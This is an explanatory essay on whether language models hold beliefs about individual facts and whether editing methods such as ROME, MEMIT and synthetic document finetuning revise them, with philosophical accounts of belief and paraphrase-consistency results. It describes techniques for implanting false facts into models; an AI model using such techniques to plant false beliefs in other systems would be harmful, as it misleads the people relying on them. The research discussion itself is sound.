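# Do language models hold beliefs about individual facts, and does editing revise them?

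## Facts, beliefs and edits

Model editing changes a trained language model so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact while its other answers stay the same. Developers want it because facts go out of date, models make mistakes, and retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Researchers often describe a successful edit as a change in what the model believes. This description assumes that a single state in the model determined all its answers about the fact, and that the edit changed that state. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such states.

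A common example in this research is about Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress. An unedited model completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit is meant to change the answer to "English". The example comes from CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false claims that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built for testing edits. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) prints the record for Darrieux.

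If the edit changed a belief, much of the model's related behavior should change too. The model should answer "English" however the user words the question. It should judge the statement "Darrieux's mother tongue was French" false. It should draw the implications, such as that Darrieux was working in a second language when she made films in French. Its advice should also change, so that it tells a biographer looking for her childhood letters that they are probably in English. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) test this last kind of change in *Believe It or Not*, using the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and check whether the wrong temperature affects the code or the estimate.

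The edit does not settle some of these consequences. If Darrieux's first language was English, she might have grown up in England, or English-speaking parents might have raised her in Bordeaux. A model that still places her birth in France has therefore made no clear mistake. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of many possible worlds, and it limits how many of an edit's consequences anyone can mark right or wrong.

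### How a model arrives at "French"

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps hundreds of times to write a long answer.

The models in this research are nearly all transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. *Failure by Interference* (2025) gives a compact account of the process. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then refines that vector layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector for "Darrieux" can take account of "Danielle". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, then works on each position by itself: it multiplies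 the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their results to what was already there. In the notation of Meng and colleagues,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution from attention and $m$ the contribution from the MLP block. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into the probabilities for the next token.

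The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. GPT-2 XL, an old model used in many editing experiments, has 1.5 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed whatever a user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, so they differ from text to text. Meng and colleagues found evidence that, when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact about a subject, the recall depends heavily on MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. On this account, an MLP block resembles a lookup table in which the vector for "Darrieux" acts as a key and the block's output as the stored information about her.

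This machinery contains no list with one entry per fact. The model computes "French" anew for every prompt, and rewording the prompt changes the activations. A single state for the fact would have to recur across all these computations, for example as the same weights that produce the answer each time or the same pattern in the activations.

### Subject, relation, object

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, or $(s, r, o)$. For example, the original fact might be (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). The edit replaces only the object with a new one, $o^*$, which gives (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, English). A template such as "The mother tongue of {} is" turns the triple into a prompt.

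Triples suit large experiments because public databases such as Wikidata already store facts in this form, and a program can produce thousands of false ones by swapping one language or city for another. A program can also work out some of what an edit implies. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these implied changes ripple effects. It gives the example that if an edit replaces a person's mother with another woman, that woman's children become the person's siblings.

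But many facts don't fit well into triples. Hase and colleagues cite a CounterFact prompt about Tom Hanks's profession for which "actor" is the only correct answer, though a web search lists 13 professions for him. Slocum and colleagues wanted to implant claims along with a background story and supporting reasons, but they had to split several paragraphs into single-sentence facts before a triple-based method could use them.

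### Three ways to change the answer

**A statement in the prompt.** The user or developer writes in the prompt that Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The weights do not change, and the effect lasts only while the statement remains in the text the model is processing. Some researchers count this as editing. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines a form of editing in which the weights stay frozen. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source. This differs from belief, because a person who answers "according to the sheet you gave me, English" may not have changed their mind.

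In a **weight edit**, an algorithm uses a short statement of the new fact to compute a small change to selected weights, usually in the MLP blocks. ROME, developed by Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in one layer. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later method in the same family.

**Further training.** Developers continue training the model on text that contains the new fact. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses many generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all take the fact for granted.

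### How researchers score an edit

An edit usually gets three scores. The names vary from paper to paper (reliability or efficacy, generality or paraphrase score, locality or specificity), but the tests are much the same. For Darrieux, CounterFact has prompts like these:

| Score | Prompt | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the edited prompt | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
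| Generalization to paraphrases | Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | English |
| Locality | The native language of Montesquieu is | French |

In the actual record, an unrelated sentence about an album comes before that paraphrase, to check that the model still gives the new answer when the surrounding text changes.

Locality matters because a crude edit can score well on the other measures while changing answers about unrelated subjects. As a comparison for ROME, Meng and colleagues used ordinary training on the new fact, confined to one layer of GPT-2 XL. It succeeded on 100% of edited prompts and 87.9% of paraphrases, but on prompts about other subjects, the correct answer was more likely than the new one only 40.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. ROME scored 100%, 96.4% and 75.4% on the same three measures.

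Those numbers are impressive, but the test is easy to pass. An edit to Darrieux counts as a success if "English" becomes more probable than "French", even if some third word is likelier than both. Some of the paraphrases are also inaccurate. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of" as a paraphrase of the edited prompt, but an English speaker from Bordeaux is from a place where people speak French. A model that completes this sentence with "English" gets credit for linking a name to a word rather than for working out what follows from the new fact.

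Edits that change a model's answer to a prompt can still fail harder tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MEMIT. On CounterFact facts, the model produced exactly the new answer to 93.4% of the edited prompts. When asked whether statements of the same new facts were true or false, it answered correctly only 37.3% of the time. After edits by nine different methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also completed negated sentences, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", with the new answer in about 67% to 77% of cases. The negation result is harder to interpret, because it matters how often an unedited model would complete the same sentence with "French", the original answer. The true-or-false result is stronger evidence against calling the edit a change of belief, because correctly judging a plain statement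 of a fact is about the least we should expect from a model that believes it.

Edits also often fail to carry over to the implications of the changed fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, describe an earlier test in which an edit changes the university that the engineer Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. (This label is imprecise, since Harvard's main campus is in neighbouring Cambridge.) Editing methods scored about 50% on questions of this type, compared with about 90% on paraphrases. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the three scores are the traditional measures, and tests of wider consequences and of naturally worded questions came later.

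### Belief and knowledge

Many papers call this "knowledge editing". Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, prefer "belief" because it is the weaker term. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, so nobody can know the false claim that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, though someone could believe it. The distinction matters because researchers mostly test editing by implanting falsehoods. Hase and colleagues complain in the 2024 paper that almost every evaluation changes true answers to false ones, which earlier work had found easier than correcting a model's mistakes. Good scores on CounterFact may therefore overstate how well the methods correct errors.

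Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean only that a model behaves as if the fact were true, while some philosophers require more than this for belief.

### One belief or many associations

One view is that an edit changes a fact-level belief, a single state about one fact that governs a model's answers, inferences and actions wherever that fact matters. If the unedited model has such a belief about Darrieux, then its answer about her mother tongue, its true-or-false judgment and its advice to the biographer all depend on it, and an edit that changes the belief properly should change all three. Meng and colleagues lean towards this view on the project page for ROME, where they distinguish knowing a fact from reciting a sentence and describe their aim as editing "a model's belief in a specific fact".

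The rival answer, the patchwork view, is that a model has many separate associations, triggered by particular wordings and contexts, rather than one state per fact. One association might link "mother tongue" and "Darrieux" to "French", while a question about her childhood letters triggers another. The associations would agree before the edit because the model was trained on mostly consistent text. An edit could then replace one and leave the other unchanged. Niu and colleagues defend a position of this kind, arguing that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that ROME changes these patterns inconsistently across different ways of expressing the same fact. Meng and colleagues themselves report that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is Seattle's landmark" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

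Deciding between the two views depends on how widely a state affects the model's answers. Where the state is stored is at most a clue, because a state spread across many layers could still govern every answer about Darrieux, while an association stored in one matrix could affect the answers to only a few wordings of a question.

Perhaps a model has something like a belief about some facts and a patchwork for the rest. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, looked for the MLP neurons most responsible for an answer and compared them across rewordings of the same question. For 77% of the facts they tested in LLaMA3-8B, all three search methods found neurons that varied too much to count as one consistent set. The neurons overlapped more for some of the other facts. The answer may also depend on how capable the model is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior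 in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted the strongest models' responses to 16 prompts about the same case, but predicted weaker models' responses much less well. The models judged these cases, such as a patient's risk of kidney disease, from details in the prompt, so the result does not transfer directly to stored facts such as Darrieux's mother tongue. A third possibility is that a model imitates many speakers and has a fairly coherent set of beliefs for each, in which case an edit might change one speaker's beliefs but not another's.

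A failed edit is hard to interpret. Hase and colleagues note that when the new answer does not carry over to related questions, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be reproducing the varied views of the people who wrote its training text. A poor edit can fail to change a belief that the model does hold. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to test unedited models.

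## Philosophical accounts of what would make a stored fact a belief

A model that completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French" has stored something about Darrieux, but storing a fact is not the same as believing it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Are language models rational?* with a dictionary and tracks in the snow. A reader can learn about the world from the dictionary, and a walker can learn from the tracks which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

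Philosophers disagree about what a system needs, beyond storing a fact, to believe it. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the most common starting point is that a belief is a propositional attitude, the mental state of having a stance on whether some proposition is true. Theories differ on whether having that state depends on how the believer behaves or on what goes on inside it. Consciousness is mostly a separate issue. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution about attributing conscious experience to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires, so a model might believe that Darrieux spoke French without experiencing anything.

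### Beliefs as the best explanation of behavior

Interpretationists base their account of belief on how people explain one another's behavior. If a biographer who speaks only English hires a French translator before visiting Darrieux's archive, we infer that she expects the letters to be in French, and we use that belief to predict what she will do next. Daniel Dennett held that any system whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is, in a phrase that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply the idea to chatbots. In their formulation, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

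A wall clock is perfectly predictable but has no beliefs, so predictability alone can't be the test. In *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder argues that a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behavior by attributing beliefs that a roughly rational agent might hold, because an interpreter can fit sufficiently strange beliefs to any behavior. If a model answers "French" to one wording of the Darrieux question and "English" to another, an interpreter could claim it believes that her mother tongue changes with the phrasing. That would fit both answers but wouldn't help predict the answer to a third wording. So interpreters need some standard of what an agent ought to believe, even though neither people nor models fully meet it.

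Under interpretationism, a belief requires the right patterns in the system's behavior as a whole but no particular internal counterpart, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Goldstein argues in a comment on the blog pauldfr that such beliefs are real rather than convenient fictions. Geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because plates belong to the best theory of the geological data, and he thinks psychologists should accept beliefs on the same terms, with behavior as the data. The blog's author replies that geologists infer plates as the causes of earthquakes and mountains, and is unsure whether the same inference works for beliefs if nobody posits an internal representation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls what models have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether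 they are real beliefs.

The dispute matters for editing. If a belief exists only as a pattern in behavior, an editing algorithm has no obvious target, though an edit could still succeed by changing that pattern.

An interpretationist chooses between a fact-level belief and a patchwork by comparing how well each predicts the model's behavior. One interpreter attributes a single belief about Darrieux and uses it to predict the model's answers to rewordings, its true-or-false judgments and its advice to the biographer. The other writes a separate rule for each trigger. If the single belief predicts about as well as the list of rules, the model has a fact-level belief in the only sense interpretationists recognize. Smolin and Wilder's experiment with one inferred degree of belief is a test of this kind.

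### Beliefs as dispositions to act

Dispositional accounts also define belief through behavior, but without an interpreter. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a version by the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, in which someone believes a proposition if and only if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were true. A disposition can exist without being exercised, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. This suits stored facts rather well. Between questions a model computes nothing and only its fixed weights remain, but it could still be disposed to treat Darrieux as a native French speaker whenever the subject comes up.

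In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to feel and think among those that make up a belief. For example, someone who believes that Darrieux grew up speaking French would be disposed to feel surprised on learning that she grew up speaking English. This version would be much harder to check in a model.

A believer's dispositions also depend on what it wants. Someone who knows that Darrieux spoke French but wants to mislead a biographer will say "English". A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether a model holds a belief, and a dispositionalist needs to observe the model in many tasks where its aims are reasonably clear. The usual editing scores cover a narrow range of dispositions, nearly all of which concern how the model finishes a sentence.

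A model can also behave like a believer for a different reason. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but it is absurd to assert because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The models largely recognized this problem. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentence an average of 53 percentage points more often when a pupil was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, so they weren't reacting to the words alone.

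The researchers then asked each model what it could say in a given state of mind and, separately, what state of mind the speaker of a given sentence might be in, and the answers didn't match. When the state of mind included evidence of rain but no belief in it, the models would only deny that it was raining. But when given the odd sentence, they answered that a person in that same state might have said it. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about "Moore's paradox", the philosophers' name for the puzzle. A dispositionalist can reply that the mismatch is itself a difference in dispositions, revealed by wider testing. That reply is fair, but it depends on somebody thinking of the wider test.

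### Beliefs as internal states

Representationalists hold that to believe that Darrieux's mother tongue was French is to have an internal state with that content, which plays the right part in producing inferences and actions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) review the main theories of what gives a state its content. The state might have its content because it carries information about Darrieux, stands in the right causal relation to her, belongs to a structure that mirrors relations in the world, or has the function of indicating facts about her. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of all these theories, but they call the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable enough dispositions to act, which belief also requires.

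Tsvetkov recounts how philosophers argued around 1990 that beliefs and desires don't correspond neatly to a neural network's computational states. Dennett's approach offered a way to keep describing networks in these terms, as a strategy for predicting what they do. A representationalist, however, has to find states that correspond to beliefs before saying that a network has any.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether a model's internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. They recommend looking inside models because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on them. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, for example, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Researchers can,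 however, read and alter every number in a model's computation, which nobody can do with a brain.

Accuracy means that the state should correctly mark claims as true or false on subjects where the model ought to be right. We attribute beliefs to a model because true ones would help explain why it performs well. The state doesn't have to be accurate on every subject. Someone trying to interpret an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. So an edited model could have a false belief about Darrieux, as long as states of the same kind are mostly right about other things.

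Coherence means that the state should be consistent with logic and meaning. If it represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and vice versa. It should represent "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. It should also handle compound sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein ask how anyone would know what the model really believes without this coherence.

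A state can be accurate on one set of sentences and still fail badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes, simple classifiers that sort statements into true and false from a model's activations. The probes did well on their original datasets, which contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found some feature that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

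Coherence alone does not make a model's marks beliefs about the real world. Suppose a model marks every sentence by whether it holds in the Sherlock Holmes stories. The marks could be perfectly coherent, with "Holmes lives in Baker Street" and its negation always getting opposite marks, and still not be beliefs about London.

Uniformity requires that the same kind of state, decoded in the same way, work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. If a model tracked truth in a piecemeal way, it would have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single belief-like representation for a probe to find.

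The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it works out what to write. In their example, a prompt describes someone leaving the house in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, so that they mark it as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may have been accurate but unused.

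These standards concern how a model represents truth in general, so they need adjusting for an edit, which concerns one fact. A model could have one state about Darrieux that governs all its behavior concerning her, and represent numbers in an entirely different way. It would fail the uniformity standard but still have a belief about that one fact. Coherence and use matter more here, because they would let one state determine the model's answer, its true-or-false judgment and its advice together. The use standard also takes behavior into account, which may answer *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, an argument against inferring beliefs from a model's internals without looking at what the model does.

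### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model only predicts text. They say it confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because this helped them do so. Likewise, one good way to predict the next word of an article about Darrieux is to represent facts about her.

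Hofweber and colleagues have a version of the objection that is harder to dismiss. They grant that a model's states may represent the world, and even that it may build a detailed world model in order to predict text, but they argue that representing something is not enough for believing it. Someone can imagine being head chef at a French restaurant, and so represent a falsehood, without making a mistake. Belief is different because truth is its standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false.

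On this argument, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because the standard for its states is whether they help match the training data, not whether they are true. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, a model that used it would be working as it should.

Most chatbots have had further training, though. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the weights to earn higher ratings. When raters reward truthful answers, the training selects internal states partly because they help the model answer truthfully. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that truth can become part of what these states are for, and that the states can then be beliefs. They think connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera might have the same effect. So might training on text that developers chose because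 it was true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

The same reasoning applies to whether a model ought to be consistent. A person with contradictory beliefs violates norms of rationality, but those norms don't apply to a toaster, so it is neither consistent nor inconsistent. Internet text often contradicts itself, so a model that aims only to match it needn't be consistent. But two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so a model that aims at truth has made a mistake if it holds both.

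Hofweber and colleagues extend this to credences, or degrees of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and define its credence in $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes and $ds(p)$ that of all the ways of saying no. If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasions such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this", its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It would go wrong for a model that lies.

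The formula allows credences in a claim and its negation that don't add up to 1. The argument that they should add up to 1 uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Darrieux's mother tongue was French and 0.6 that it wasn't. If it was French, the score is $0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.45$; if not, it is $0.7^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.65$. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate whether or not it was French. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate whatever the truth is. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid credences that break those laws.

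The argument about training is open to doubt, as Hofweber and colleagues say themselves, because human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe, not to what is true. The comparison with evolution creates another difficulty. If the process that shaped a system determines what its states are for, then human brain states might be for leaving descendants, and we would have to explain how our own beliefs came to aim at truth. A defender can answer that evolution favored some of those states because they were accurate. But training may also have preserved some of a pretrained model's states because their accuracy helped with prediction. The distinction between pretrained models and models trained for truthfulness then looks less sharp than the argument requires.

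GPT-2 XL, the model used in many of the ROME experiments, was not trained for truthfulness. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it probably had no beliefs, so no edit could have revised one, however well the new answer spread to related questions. They regard an edit to a chatbot trained to be truthful as a change imposed from outside rather than a rational response to evidence, but they hold that the norms of coherence still apply to the resulting state.

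Their account also leaves the main question about Darrieux open. It gives a reason why a chatbot's answers about her ought to agree, but doesn't show that they are likely to. When the answers disagree, as after a failed edit, the model may only be reproducing contradictory text.

### The model, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot asked to play a badly informed film fan says that Darrieux grew up speaking English, we wouldn't conclude that the chatbot believes it. But if the helpful assistant is also a character that the model has learned to play, it is unclear whose belief the assistant expresses when it says that she grew up speaking French.

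In a 2024 paper on the problems of model editing, Hase and colleagues compare treating a language model as an agent, an agent simulator, or a database. An agent has one set of beliefs of its own. An agent simulator has learned from text by many authors, and predicts what each kind of author would write by representing what that author thinks and intends. This view comes from Jacob Andreas (2022), who held that beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". A database does not aim to store only true or consistent information, and if two of its entries conflict, the people who built it are responsible.

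An edit means something different depending on whether the model is an agent, a simulator of different speakers, or a database. An agent that comes to believe that Darrieux's mother tongue was English should use the new fact whenever it speaks for itself. For a simulator, the instruction to change "French" to "English" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which speaker's belief should change. The new answer might appear when the model writes as a reference book but not when it writes a conversation between two French film fans. In a database, the edit changes one entry, and somebody has to find and update the related ones. Hase and colleagues think that training for truthfulness makes models somewhat more like agents, but that nobody knows how much.

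A simulator and a patchwork can fail in similar ways, so a useful test would vary the speaker and the wording separately. If the model answers "English" under every rewording when it writes as one speaker, but not when it writes as another, the edit probably changed a simulated speaker's belief. If the answer changes with the wording whoever is speaking, the patchwork view explains the result better.

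Some philosophers would attribute beliefs to the conversation instead. In the same blog comment, Goldstein suggests that each conversation with a model is its own agent, and that looking for a single set of beliefs for the whole model is misguided. Chalmers similarly identifies the thing we talk to as a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider this a strong candidate for where the mind is, because attention links earlier and later stages of the conversation by carrying information forward. They also take seriously two views on which the mind belongs to a persona.

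If each conversation has its own beliefs, a model that answers "French" in one chat and "English" in another hasn't contradicted itself, any more than two people who disagree have. This defense is stronger when the conversations contain different evidence or reasoning than when they differ only in how the user phrased the question. Smolin and Wilder found, for instance, that copies of a model that had reasoned separately about the same case often reported different probabilities. The defense would also excuse much of the inconsistency across reworded questions, since researchers usually put each one to the model in a fresh conversation. But if only the phrasing differs, the phrasing must have produced the difference in belief (random sampling aside), as the patchwork view predicts.

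Every conversation with a model starts from the same weights, so editing a fact stored in those weights changes the starting point of every conversation.

### Does inconsistency rule out belief?

If belief required perfect consistency, people would have no beliefs either. Smolin and Wilder point out that human answers shift with the framing of a question and break the laws of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of belief useful.

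In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that the question of whether someone believes something sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. Someone slowly forgetting an old roommate's surname may remember it on some days and not on others. On a dispositional account, she has some of the dispositions that go with the belief and lacks the rest, and once we have described which ones she has, there is no further fact about whether she believes it. An edit could leave a model in this condition, with some dispositions that fit "English" and others that still fit "French".

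Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a related idea in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), that people have information available for some purposes and not for others. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" does when asked. Fragmented beliefs can also conflict. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of this picture on different occasions, and corrected it when he noticed the conflict.

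A defender of belief in language models can say that their beliefs are fragmented, as ours are. A critic can reply that the degree and pattern of the inconsistency matter. A model may have a few competing beliefs about Darrieux if each fragment serves many tasks, but if every wording has its own fragment, this defence is no different from the patchwork view.

People with fragmented beliefs usually find it easier to recognize a fact than to produce it, as with "dreamt", and they often repair a contradiction once they see both halves. By contrast, the edited Qwen model in the tests by Liu and colleagues nearly always produced the new answer but usually misjudged plain statements of the same fact. A person who readily says that Darrieux's mother tongue was English will hardly ever deny it when you say it back a moment later, so comparing models with inconsistent humans doesn't make that result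 look any more like belief.

The table applies these accounts to an unedited model and the claim that Darrieux's mother tongue was French.

| Account | Evidence for a belief | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Attributing this one belief predicts the model's answers and advice across wordings and tasks | Separate rules for separate wordings predict clearly better |
| Dispositional accounts | The model acts as if the claim were true wherever it matters, given its aims | It completes the sentence with "French" but ignores the fact when advising the biographer |
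| Representational accounts | An internal state has this content, and altering it changes both the answer and the advice | Unrelated states produce the answer for different wordings, or altering the state changes nothing |
| Truth as the standard of belief | Developers trained the model to be truthful | The model learned only to predict text, however accurate its answers |
| Agent simulator | The answer is stable for each simulated speaker, who then holds the belief | The answer changes with the wording while the speaker stays the same |
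| Fragmentation and in-between belief | Each fragment serves many tasks, and the model repairs conflicts when it meets both halves | Trivial rewordings change the answer, and the conflict remains when both halves are in view |

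## Whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded

A model with a single state representing Darrieux's mother tongue should answer "French" whether the user asks for her native language or the language she grew up speaking. Researchers can test this paraphrase consistency in unedited models without looking inside them. The results also give a baseline for judging edits.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

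*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a television series' original network. Each relation has an average of about nine templates with roughly the same meaning. For example, "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should both lead to Showtime. The researchers tested BERT and similar models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. The models could choose only among the possible answers for each relation, which made agreement easier.

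The consistency score is the percentage of template pairs that get the same answer. A relation with $n$ templates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so nine templates make 36. If seven of the nine produce "French" and two produce "Italian", 21 pairs agree on "French" and one on "Italian", for a score of 22/36, or 61.1%. BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models, had the same average score. The least consistent, ALBERT-base, scored 49.8%.

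BERT-large's consistency varied widely between relations, with 92% on capital cities but 44% on ownership. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with "Madagascar". It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard template, 65.7% with at least one template, and 29.5% with all of them. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%), as we'd expect if it had stored something about the first group and was guessing about the second.

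### Steady accuracy, changing answers

Newer models are much larger and answer in their own words. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 of them on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning or barely changed the words. Human reviewers of about 1,250 question-paraphrase pairs agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time. The models always produced their most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain why their answers differed between wordings.

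Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. But similar averages can hide many changed answers. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions in two wordings, A and B:

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong under A | 15 | 5 |

Accuracy is 80% under both wording A and wording B, but the model is right under only one of them for 30 of the 100 questions. In general, if $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the number of correct answers changes by $c - b$, although $b + c$ answers have changed. Whether the model is right under A also barely predicts whether it is right under B. It is right under B 81% of the time when it was right under A (65/80) and 75% of the time when it was wrong (15/20). If one state per fact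 governed the model's answers, its results under the two wordings should be much more closely linked.

Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as right or wrong, or as not attempted if the model declined a factual question. Their mismatch rate is the percentage of questions whose grade under the original wording differs from the most common grade across all wordings.

| Benchmark | Lowest mismatch rate | Highest mismatch rate |
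|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.8% (Qwen-2.5 7B) | 21.8% (Qwen-3 1.7B) |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1% (GPT-4.1) | 23.1% (Qwen-3 1.7B) |
| GSM8K | 2.7% (GPT-4.1-mini) | 17.7% (Qwen-3 0.6B) |
| MATH-500 | 4.1% (GPT-4.1-mini) | 23.3% (Qwen-3 0.6B) |

The lowest SimpleQA figure is misleading because Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer 97% of the questions. The mathematics results matter less here because a model has to work out those answers and can make a mistake regardless of what it believes.

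Qwen-3 1.7B behaves much like the imaginary model. On TruthfulQA its accuracy was 16.9% both under the original wording and by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 23.1%. The reported flip rates imply that about 5.7% of the questions lost a correct answer and about the same share gained one. The other half of the mismatches were between a wrong answer and no answer, so they reflect a change in how readily the model guesses as much as a change in what it treats as true. The mismatch rate also misses some inconsistency, because two different wrong answers get the same grade.

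Still, real models' answers are much more closely linked than those in the example. GPT-4.1's majority vote across wordings was correct for 94% of the TruthfulQA questions it answered correctly in their original wording, and for 13.5% of the questions it didn't. Even for Qwen-3 1.7B, the figures were 66% and 7%. The original wording counts as one of the votes, which strengthens the link a little. Something about each fact carries over from one wording to another. This could be a single state, but separate associations would also often agree if the model learned them from consistent text.

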